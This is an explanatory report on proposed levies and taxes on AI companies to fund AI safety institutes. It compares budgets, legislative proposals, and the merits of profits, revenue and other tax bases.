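# Charging AI and technology companies to fund safety institutions

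## What a safety levy is and which bodies it would fund

A safety levy is a compulsory charge that AI or technology companies pay to fund safety institutions, meaning bodies outside the companies that research, test, audit or regulate AI for serious risks. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission's list of such risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI systems, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Since 2023 the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have each set up an office to deal with these risks, and New York State is now adding its own. Taxpayers fund the three older offices, and a safety levy would shift some or all of that cost to the companies.

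In public finance, a *levy* is any compulsory payment charged to a defined industry, such as a city's charge on hotels of £2 a night for each occupied room. Levies can be taxes or fees. A *tax* raises money for general public purposes, as value added tax does. A *fee* recovers the cost of a service or of regulation from those who cause it, as a passport fee does. The *base* is the quantity to which the rate applies. For petrol duty, it is the number of litres sold. *Earmarking*, or hypothecation, reserves the proceeds by law for one purpose. The British television licence fee, for example, goes to the BBC. *Cost recovery* means setting a charge to raise exactly what the funded body spends, much as flat owners split the bill for mending a shared lift.

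Earmarking and cost recovery are separate choices. Even if the city reserved its hotel charge for lifeguards, in a good summer it could collect far more than they cost.

A safety levy takes money from AI and technology companies and gives it to outside safety bodies. People who want AI companies to "pay for safety" may have something else in mind. One common demand is that companies spend more on safety in-house. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety and transparency law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, works partly in this way because it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Complying costs money, but the company hires the staff and directs their work. Another demand is that technology companies pay more into general public funds, for instance through a digital services tax, a national tax on the revenue that large technology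 companies earn from users in that country. Such a tax can raise a great deal, but none of it has to go to safety, and a finance ministry could spend it all on hospitals.

Mandatory safety audits are a borderline case. Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. A developer that hires an auditor to comply pays an outside body, but it is buying a service and can choose the seller unless the law says otherwise.

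### The bodies that could receive the money

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, develops testing methods and gives grants to outside researchers. It has no power to regulate. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which puts its funding at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). The department says £60 million a year is enough to maintain current operations, but it is a 9 per cent cut in cash terms, and inflation will reduce its value further by 2030. The money comes from the department's research budget, which is funded by general taxation. AISI receives about 0.4 per cent of that budget over the four years, while the Met Office, the national weather service, gets more than five times as much as AISI in 2026/27. DSIT calls these figures a guide and may move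 money between programmes.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The centre evaluates American and foreign models for their capabilities, their vulnerabilities and their potential to aid cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment.

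Congress pays for the centre through NIST's annual appropriation. For fiscal year 2026 it directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The centre therefore has no guaranteed minimum. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for NIST's AI work to receive full resources, cites the same two sums. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million and requests $16 million more, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the total as $28 million. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. NIST expected to publish eight testing reports in 2027 with the extra money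 and four without it. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Congress has not yet approved the request. It had passed none of the regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when that year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the Senate's bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, shows $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate line for the centre. The House is discussing a larger sum. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise its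 funding. In November, Obernolte and his colleagues were hoping to pass AI legislation before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, with $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. Congress would still have to appropriate any money it authorised.

Unlike both, the EU AI Office enforces law. It is part of the European Commission and is funded from the EU's general budget. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How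 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. That is more than a hundred times what the British institute spends in a year. Fines cannot replace a levy, however, because they punish breaches and the income disappears if companies obey, so no office can rely on it to hire staff.

Staff numbers are the available measure of the Office's size, as neither of the two published counts comes with a budget. The European Commission lists more than 125 people in six units on the Office's page. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a later reply to a member of the European Parliament, which puts the total at over 140, of whom over 40 work in the AI safety unit. Some of the other hundred enforce the AI Act, but the Office also has units for robotics, health and innovation policy, and a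 levy paid to the Office as a whole would support those too. The American centre also has mixed purposes, and NIST justifies the extra $16 million partly as a way to speed up the global adoption of American AI. A legislature that wanted to fund only safety work would have to define that work in the statute, because naming the recipient would not restrict how the money is used.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) is the newest of the four. It will implement the RAISE Act and oversee large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must register by 1 January 2027. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers reported no budget for DIGIT, but unlike the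 other three, it gets money from an assessment that bills developers for their share of the regulator's costs. The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, which will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. The donations are outside money for safety work, but they are not a levy because they were voluntary.

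### The budgets beside the industry's spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most visibly on data centres. The Financial Times compiled the figure after first-quarter results, and Tom's Hardware reported it in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That averages roughly $1.4 million a minute. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend each safety budget at that rate. The dollar figure for the British budget is based on ABC News's estimate that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of it.

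| Sum | Amount | Equivalent time at $725 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 | £60 million (about $80 million) | 58 minutes |
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 7 minutes |
| US centre, fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | 20 minutes |
| US centre, House proposal, per year | $100 million | 73 minutes |
| Binghamton centre, donations and capital (not annual) | $55 million | 40 minutes |

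These ratios show that the industry could plainly afford a levy, but they are a poor guide to how much money safety institutions need. Most of the cost of a data centre is chips, buildings and power, while a testing team spends mainly on salaries and computing time, and there is no reason for the two to grow at the same rate. The four companies also only partly represent the developers whose models the institutions test, since they don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which have to register in New York.

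The British and American offices together cost about $90 million a year. A charge of just over 0.01 per cent on the four companies' capital spending would cover that. A charge of 1 per cent would raise $7.25 billion, about eighty times as much. Anyone who proposes that rate has to explain either what much larger institutions would do with the money or why the companies should pay more than the institutions cost.

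### Why the industry and not the taxpayer

The most familiar argument for a levy is that AI developers should pay for the risks they impose on others. A factory that pours waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, and the people downstream bear the damage. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its price leaves out. The textbook remedy, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the damage. On this view, an AI developer is like the factory. It collects the revenue from a more capable model, while strangers bear much of the loss if a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital.

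On this argument, companies should pay in proportion to the risk they create. A careful company would owe less than a careless one of the same size, and a small company with a dangerous model might owe more than a large one with a harmless model. The charge should equal the expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage) minus whatever the courts would make the company pay anyway. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage that nobody could collect compensation for, the annual charge would be $100 million. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart with any confidence, so the argument supports having a charge much better than it settles the amount.

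The externality argument also gives little guidance on where the money should go. A Pigouvian charge works by making the risky activity more expensive, even if the treasury spends the proceeds on roads. Justifying a safety levy requires the further claim that spending on safety institutions reduces the harm by more than other uses of the money would.

Cost recovery is a more modest argument. It holds that frontier AI companies should pay for the office that supervises them, because without them it would not be needed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, found a "strong case for exploring industry contributions" to safety testing and monitoring, and noted that many other regulated sectors already work this way. The paper named no amount, but under cost recovery the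 supervised companies would together pay what supervision costs, up to the institution's budget, with each company's share based on the work it causes.

It can be hard to decide which costs a company has caused. The cost of testing a company's new model is easy to attribute to that company, but the cost of basic research on how to test models is harder to attribute to anyone. NIST also wants the American centre to analyse frontier models from China, whose makers an American levy might never reach. If American companies paid for that analysis, they would be covering a cost that their Chinese rivals created. Strict cost recovery would therefore fund only part of these institutions' work, and taxpayers would have to fund the rest.

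The remaining argument is that markets supply too little safety knowledge. A reliable way to detect that a model can help build a weapon is useful to every developer and every government, and one user's benefit takes nothing from another's. Economists call such knowledge a public good. Suppose a testing method costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five companies and $30 million to everyone else. The total benefit is $50 million, but no company will fund the method alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. DSIT appealed to the same reasoning when it opened an AISI grant fund in 2025 and gave priority to work that would not happen without public support.

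A levy solves the problem among the companies by making all five contribute. But in this example they receive only 40 per cent of the benefit, so if everyone pays in proportion to their benefit, the companies owe $4 million of the $10 million and the public owes the rest. This is therefore the weakest of the three arguments for charging the industry the full amount. A similar problem arises between countries, because British taxpayers are paying for research that developers and governments elsewhere can use for free.

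The arguments can therefore imply very different sums for the same company. An advocate who uses the externality to justify a levy but cost recovery to set its size has switched principles. That may be a sensible compromise, given how little anyone knows about the probabilities, but the advocate can no longer claim that the companies are paying for the risk they create.

The simplest alternative is to keep funding safety institutions from general taxation. Everyone benefits from fewer disasters, the sums are tiny relative to national budgets, and the government would not need to define a new tax base or collect from a new class of payer. AI companies may well prefer this option, as OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The drawback is that the institution must compete for money with everything else the government does, although it can sometimes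 gain at the expense of other programmes. The 2027 request would cut NIST's budget by 28 per cent, excluding projects added by individual members of Congress, but more than double the AI centre's share. The centre is held at $10 million by a decision about priorities, and Congress would still have a say in that decision under a levy unless the law also let the centre keep the proceeds. The NIST account that funds the centre currently shows no income from fees or any other outside source.

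## Proposals to charge AI companies, and what each would fund

### Harari's 20 per cent and the one-third call

At a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva in July 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called for a law requiring AI companies to commit 20 per cent of their investment spending to safety. He also proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who create bots and leave them uncontrolled. Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust*, describe the spending rule as "minimum investment requirements" and give no percentage.

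Harari's rule would have required companies to fund their own safety work rather than pay a levy. A developer could have complied by hiring safety researchers and buying them computing time.

A 20 per cent charge on profits would affect companies differently from Harari's rule, which is based on investment, meaning what a company spends on research, chips and buildings. A young developer that invests $10 billion in a year and makes a loss would have to spend $2 billion on safety under Harari's rule but would owe nothing under the profits charge, however dangerous its models were. An established company with $10 billion of profit and $2 billion of AI investment would have to spend $400 million on safety under Harari's rule and would owe $2 billion under the profits charge.

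Taken literally, 20 per cent of investment is also a vast sum. For Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, it would be $145 billion of their planned capital spending in 2026, or about 1,600 times what the British and American testing offices together cost each year. Safety research could not absorb that much in a year or two. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their ordinary security and reliability work as safety, so someone would have to audit what they counted.

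Two months later Harari proposed something much closer to a safety levy, with money going from the industry to outside bodies. He said at the CogX Festival in London that governments should tax major investments in AI to pay for regulation and for institutions that can keep the technology under control (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). Taylor reports no rate, and it isn't clear who would pay. If a venture fund puts $5 billion into a developer and the developer spends the money on a data centre, a government could tax the fund, the developer or both.

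Harari also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) with 24 others. The paper, released in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024, called on "major tech companies and public funders" to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It described that share as comparable to their spending on making AI more capable.

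The one-third call applies to a smaller base than Harari's July rule of 20 per cent, so it can require less spending on safety. If a company spends $10 billion on AI research and another $50 billion on data centres, the one-third call would have it spend $3.3 billion on safety. Harari's rule would require $12 billion, if his "investment spending" includes data centres.

Bengio and colleagues argue that safety problems need dedicated work because more computing power alone will not solve them, though it can improve capabilities. They estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. Publications are a rough guide to spending, since companies keep much of their research private. Even if safety's share of budgets had been 10 per cent, meeting the call would have more than tripled it.

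The paper's broad list of safety research includes tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for understanding what happens inside a model, as well as work on bias and on making AI systems behave predictably in new situations. A company that makes its chatbot more dependable for paying customers could count some of that work towards its third for safety research, and the paper doesn't propose anyone to check what companies count.

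Some of the money would come from taxpayers and go to outside researchers, because the call also covers public funders, who pay for research at universities and institutes. Bengio and colleagues also say that national institutions will need far more money and talent than almost any current plan gives them. They don't say where that money should come from, but a levy is one possible source.

Neither demand has become law. OpenAI made a similar pledge voluntarily in 2023, promising 20 per cent of its computing power to a safety team, but disbanded the team within a year, according to *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Instead of a levy, the group proposes a tax incentive for companies that do safety and security research. Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue more generally in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that governments can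 use tax policy to encourage safer systems, and they describe investment in safety as "anemic".

A tax incentive may well lead companies to do more safety research, but the companies choose the research and the treasury gives up the revenue. For example, a 20 per cent tax credit on $1 billion of company spending would cost the treasury $200 million. That is more than twice what the British and American offices cost in a year, and neither office would receive any of it.

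### Levies that could pay for outside safety work

The most detailed design for a levy with safety research among its uses comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular subject. Sammet and Wale, in *Data taxation*, wrote it for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. They would tax anyone who trains a sufficiently large model. In its simplest form the formula is:

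Fee = parameters × bytes of training data × price − exemption

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The price varies with the type of data, and the fee cannot fall below zero. Anyone who further trains an existing model pays the difference between the new fee and the old one.

Sammet and Wale illustrate the formula with a $1 billion tax on ChatGPT, which they assume has 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. With no exemption, that implies a rate of about $1.27 × 10^-16, which is multiplied by the number of parameters and the number of bytes. At the same rate, a small model for detecting skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents. Multiplying the two quantities widens the gap between large and small models, so the tax can fall on very large general models while sparing narrow ones.

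The $1 billion tax is 200 times what Sammet and Wale estimate a ChatGPT training run cost. They want to discourage such models, and few developers would pay that much. But a tax that stops the training raises no money, so a safety institute that depended on it would lose its income as the policy began to work.

They are also flexible about how the money is spent. They first direct it to social programmes, such as retraining and a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone), and later add AI safety research and transfers from rich countries to poorer ones as options. An international body, perhaps under the United Nations, could negotiate the division, and they suggest calling it the Organization for Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Progress. Its main job would be to supervise the tax, and safety research would have to compete for funding with every other use that its member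 states favoured.

One reader of the proposal questioned whether a tax was the right tool. The reader argued that carbon taxes suit a problem with billions of polluters, but perhaps 20 companies at most can meaningfully advance AI, so governments could simply require them to get permission from an international body. The reader conceded that a tax, unlike permits, would raise revenue. If that is the main reason to prefer a tax, its advocates need to be much more specific about how they would spend the money.

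*Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, another post on the same forum, comes closest to a safety levy on profits. It suggests considering a tax on "profits generated through the use of AI" to fund "non-profit research in safety, alignment, and safe but useful tools". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The tax might fall on companies that build or distribute AI, or on any business that uses certain classes of model. The post presents these as options to examine, and they are separate from Harari's 20 per cent.

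The author expects that spending on safety research would be easy to increase because so few people now work in the field. But the shortage could equally slow the growth of research. If a levy suddenly doubled the money available, laboratories might first bid up the pay of existing researchers, and the extra research would have to wait until universities had trained more people. A small levy that grew over several years would avoid some of this.

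IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* argues for earmarking AI taxes, as the American petrol tax is earmarked for highways. Its suggested uses include safety research, electricity grid upgrades, worker training, education technology and open-source AI models. Some of these would help the industry that pays the tax. A better grid, for instance, makes it easier to build data centres. A government could therefore comply with a law that reserved the proceeds for "AI-related causes" without funding safety institutions.

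Fees for regulators avoid much of this vagueness because they exist to fund the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper leans toward this approach, and New York has gone further with its assessment to fund DIGIT. The assessment does not require developers to share their profits or compensate displaced workers, so the law could pass without settling whether they should.

### Taxes for workers and the public

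Most recent proposals are about jobs. If AI replaces workers, a government loses the taxes on their wages just as more people need its help. In Britain, almost half of tax receipts come from income tax and national insurance, compared with about 11 per cent from corporation tax and 4 per cent from capital gains tax, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*.

In its 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI asked governments to rely more on taxes on profits and capital gains, and to consider new taxes on automated labour, with incentives for firms that keep and retrain their staff. The company's list of AI risks also included misuse and systems that evade human control. But it intended the taxes to fund government social programmes, as Bloomberg Tax reports in *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

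Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that the federal government could take 3 per cent of the revenue that companies earn from the use of their models and have it "redistributed in some way" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). He called this a reasonable solution and acknowledged that it was against his own economic interest. On $3 billion of taxable revenue, the tax would raise $90 million, enough to run the British and American offices for a year. However, Amodei proposed it as a response to unemployment and did not assign any of the money to safety institutions.

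He returned to the subject in a June 2026 essay without repeating the figure. He wrote that a universal basic income might become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, and that governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. The essay also proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). At about the same time, Anthropic committed $200 million to a fund that will study and test public policies (Fortune, 2026). This contribution is voluntary and will pay for research into the economic effects of AI.

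Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has suggested that AI companies contribute to a federal fund that would "reinvest in workers". Bloomberg Tax found no amount in his proposal and could not establish whether the contribution would be a tax, so it is unclear whether companies would have to pay. When Bloomberg Tax wrote, nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress. By the end of August 2026 there were two detailed texts, one from Senator Bernie Sanders and one from Representative Greg Casar.

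#### Casar's tax on tokens or revenue

Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026 with two Democratic colleagues, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Osmonbekov reports that large AI companies would pay either 2 per cent of the value of the tokens their models process or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services and from certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever is higher.

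A company with $1 billion of such revenue and tokens worth $1.2 billion would pay $30 million, the larger of the $24 million due on its tokens and the $30 million due on its revenue. It would pay the token amount only if its tokens were worth more than $1.5 billion. These rates apply when unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and they rise as unemployment goes up.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would create jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care. Casar's office argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would also save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies now get when they automate a job.

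The bill would separately authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study how AI affects pay, hours and temporary work, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. That is twice what Congress gave the American testing centre in fiscal 2026. The bill has no comparable provision for testing AI models.

The U.S. Congress text of the bill, H.R. 10044, shows that the House referred it to the Committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. By 20 August, one more Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, had backed it, but no Republicans had. If it doesn't pass before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

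#### Sanders's tax on equity

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, released the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments owned by a state, such as the one Norway built from its oil income. The bill would make the largest AI companies pay such a fund a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their equity, in shares. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the tax would apply to new companies once their annual AI sales reached $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business, so that the public would own a stake only in the AI business.

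Sanders justifies the tax by saying that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity and that humanity should therefore benefit from the wealth, as Leddy quotes him in *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. This is a claim to part-ownership, and it would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. Mollenkamp reports in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support priorities such as education, health care and housing.

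The bill addresses safety through the mandate of the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, which would run the fund. The President would nominate its seven members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Their mandate would include public safety, worker welfare, fair competition and environmental sustainability. If the fund's shares carried ordinary voting rights, holding half of a company's equity would give the commission great influence over what the company released and when. In that case, the commission might do more for safety as a shareholder than a testing institute could with a modest grant. But it would also have a financial interest in the company's growth, which a testing institute should not have.

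The text released by the Office of Sen. Sanders cites as support OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund and an Anthropic proposal for a sovereign wealth fund that would also "shape the sector's behavior". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, which is much less than agreeing to a half stake. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would tell Osmonbekov whether it supported the proposed taxes or public-ownership schemes.

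LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* calls the bill an important step in mitigating the risks of AI. Its writers say that Sanders put their own idea into practice. Their view of the bill is plausible if the main risk is a concentration of wealth and power, but it is harder to see how dividends and housing programmes would stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. The bill has not become law, and Mollenkamp considered that unlikely while Republicans control Congress.

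#### Other taxes with similar aims

Several other politicians and business figures support taxing AI to pay for the disruption it causes. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed an excise tax and a change in how data centres are taxed, with some of the revenue going to displaced workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, would base an AI tax partly on data centres' energy use and invest the proceeds in workers. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has said that his firm would be willing to pay a 10 per cent tax on its use of AI tokens. The investment firm Bridgewater has also proposed a token tax.

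Bill Gates wants taxes on tokens and robots. In *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, Pringle (2026) reports his complaint that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gates sees the taxes partly as a way to counter this by making machines more expensive relative to workers. He also expects the federal government to need new revenue if fewer people earn wages.

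Outside the United States, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a levy of 1 to 1.5 per cent to fund culture. The proposal is a useful comparison because it has three features that a safety levy would need: earmarked revenue, a definite rate and support from an AI executive.

The most international of these schemes is a global tax on corporate profits, with higher rates for the most profitable companies. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests building it on the existing international agreement for a minimum corporate tax. The tax is meant to protect national tax revenues as income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. Governments could spend some of their share on safety institutions, as they can with any other tax.

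### The proposals side by side

The table brings together the proposals whose terms are clear enough to compare. New York's assessment appears last because it is already law.

| Proposal | Payer | Base | Rate | Recipient | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harari, July 2023 | AI companies | Investment spending | 20% | The companies' own safety work | Public call |
| Harari, September 2023 | Unclear | Major AI investments | None reported | Regulation and institutions to control AI | Public call |
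| Bengio and colleagues | Technology companies and public funders | AI research budgets | At least one-third | Safety and ethical-use research | Public call |
| Sammet and Wale | Anyone training a large model | Parameters multiplied by data | $1 billion in the ChatGPT example | Social programmes, with safety research as an option | Forum proposal |
| *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* | Companies that build, distribute or use AI | Profits from AI | Options to examine | Non-profit safety research and safe tools | Forum proposal |
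| Amodei | AI companies | Revenue from model use | 3% | Redistribution, unspecified | Suggestion |
| Kelly | AI companies | Unspecified | Unspecified | Workers | Suggestion |
| Casar | Large AI companies | Token value or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Work Protection Administration | House bill, referred to committees |
| Sanders | Companies with $200 million in AI sales | Equity | 50%, once | Dividends and social programmes | Senate proposal, not enacted |
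| New York | Large frontier developers | The regulator's costs | Each developer's share | DIGIT | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 |

Of the ten proposals, only Harari's September proposal, the forum post on profits and New York's assessment would definitely direct money from the industry to outside safety work. Harari's proposal sets no rate and the forum post lists options, so New York's assessment is the only one of the three that a company could be billed for. The data tax might fund safety research, depending on what governments decided.

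The larger taxes could still fund safety institutions if their sponsors wanted them to. On $100 billion of taxable revenue, Casar's 3 per cent rate would raise $3 billion. Setting aside 3 per cent of that for safety would provide $90 million, as much as the British and American offices cost together. The jobs programme would keep the other 97 per cent, so the safety share need not seriously harm the workers the bill is meant to help.

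The harder problem is that neither tax ties its revenue to the needs of a safety budget. Casar's rate is lowest when unemployment is low, but a dangerous model could appear in a year when almost everyone has a job. Sanders's fund would receive shares, so it would have to wait for dividends or sell some of them before it could pay testers. A legislator who wanted to add safety to either bill would need to name the institution as a recipient and also give it a fixed annual amount.

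## Profits, revenue, computing, tokens or shares as the thing charged

The choice of base can matter more than the rate. In an invented example, Company A only develops AI models, has $47 billion of annual revenue and makes no profit. Company B sells advertising, software and cloud services as well as AI, and has $400 billion of annual revenue and $100 billion of profit. A 20 per cent levy on profits raises nothing from A and $20 billion from B. A 3 per cent levy on revenue raises $1.41 billion from A and $12 billion from B.

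A company pays the same under either levy if its profit is 15 per cent of its revenue. B's profit is 25 per cent of its revenue, so B would prefer the revenue levy, while A would prefer the profits levy.

### Profits

Companies already calculate their profits for shareholders and tax authorities, so a profits levy needs few new records. Its main weakness is that it misses developers that spend more than they earn. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. The levy would miss all three, although a safety institution would want to test their models. Such companies could also pay little for years after becoming profitable, because tax systems commonly let companies deduct past losses from later profits. If a company lost $30 billion and then began to earn $10 billion a year, it might owe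 little for another three years.

Deductions shrink the base further. American companies can deduct the full cost of qualifying data-centre equipment in the year they buy it, under a rule called 100 per cent bonus depreciation. Suppose a company earns $60 billion before the cost of chips and spends $50 billion on chips. Its taxable profit is $10 billion, and it owes $2 billion at a 20 per cent rate. If it had to spread the cost evenly over five years, its taxable profit in the first year would be $50 billion and it would owe $10 billion. The company pays the difference in later years, when it has no deductions left for those chips, but it can keep postponing the tax by buying more chips.

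Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 per cent for Alphabet, 3.6 per cent for Meta, 2.4 per cent for Microsoft and 1.4 per cent for Amazon, compared with a statutory rate of 21 per cent. If deductions alone brought Company B's tax rate down to 2.4 per cent, its taxable profit would be about $11 billion, and a 20 per cent levy on that would raise $2.3 billion instead of $20 billion. A legislature could avoid much of this loss by charging the profit that companies report to shareholders, which they have less reason to understate.

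A group can also move profit abroad by having an affiliate in a low-tax country own the model and charge the American company a licence fee to use it. If B's affiliate charged $60 billion, B's American profit would fall to $40 billion and the levy to $8 billion. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025) finds that oil, gas and mining multinationals book a third of their profits in countries where they extract nothing. AI companies may well be able to shift more, because they can move the ownership of a model abroad, while a mining company can't move a mine.

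Some economists still prefer to tax profits, because a company can then use AI in whatever way earns the most before the government takes its share. Representative Casar responds, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. The economists' argument is strong for a general tax but much weaker for a safety levy, which has to raise money while some leading developers are still making losses.

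#### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a charge on very large profits only. AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The promise would be voluntary, so the clause is not a levy, but a legislature could put the same formula into a tax. It works like income tax, with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy:

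| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company gives |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit.

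Company B would owe nothing, because the free bracket covers the first $120 billion of profit if world output is $120 trillion a year. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the full report on the clause, found that only one existing company, Saudi Aramco, made enough profit to owe anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made a profit equal to about 0.06 per cent of world output.

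The high threshold keeps the expected cost of the promise low. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that cost at about $649 million in today's terms. But a safety institution that relied on the clause might wait decades for its first payment, and a model could help someone build a weapon long before its developer earned a thousandth of world output.

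An ordinary profits levy could still copy parts of the clause's design. The clause counts the whole group's profit, so a company gains nothing by moving profit to an affiliate. Its higher rates apply only to profit above each threshold, so the company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar of profit. But O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find contractual loopholes or use creative accounting.

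### Revenue

Revenue is harder to hide than profit because the buyer also has a record of the sale. A company can't reduce its revenue by buying chips or paying a licence fee to its own affiliate. A revenue levy also applies to developers that make losses, which is why Company A owes $1.41 billion.

For a conglomerate, the hard part is deciding which revenue comes from AI. If only a tenth of Company B's revenue counts, the levy applies to $40 billion and it owes $1.2 billion. It then pays less than Company A, although its total revenue is more than eight times as large.

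| | Company A | Company B, everything counts | Company B, a tenth counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue charged | $47 billion | $400 billion | $40 billion |
| Profit charged | $0 | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 3% revenue levy | $1.41 billion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 20% profits levy | $0 | $20 billion | $2 billion |

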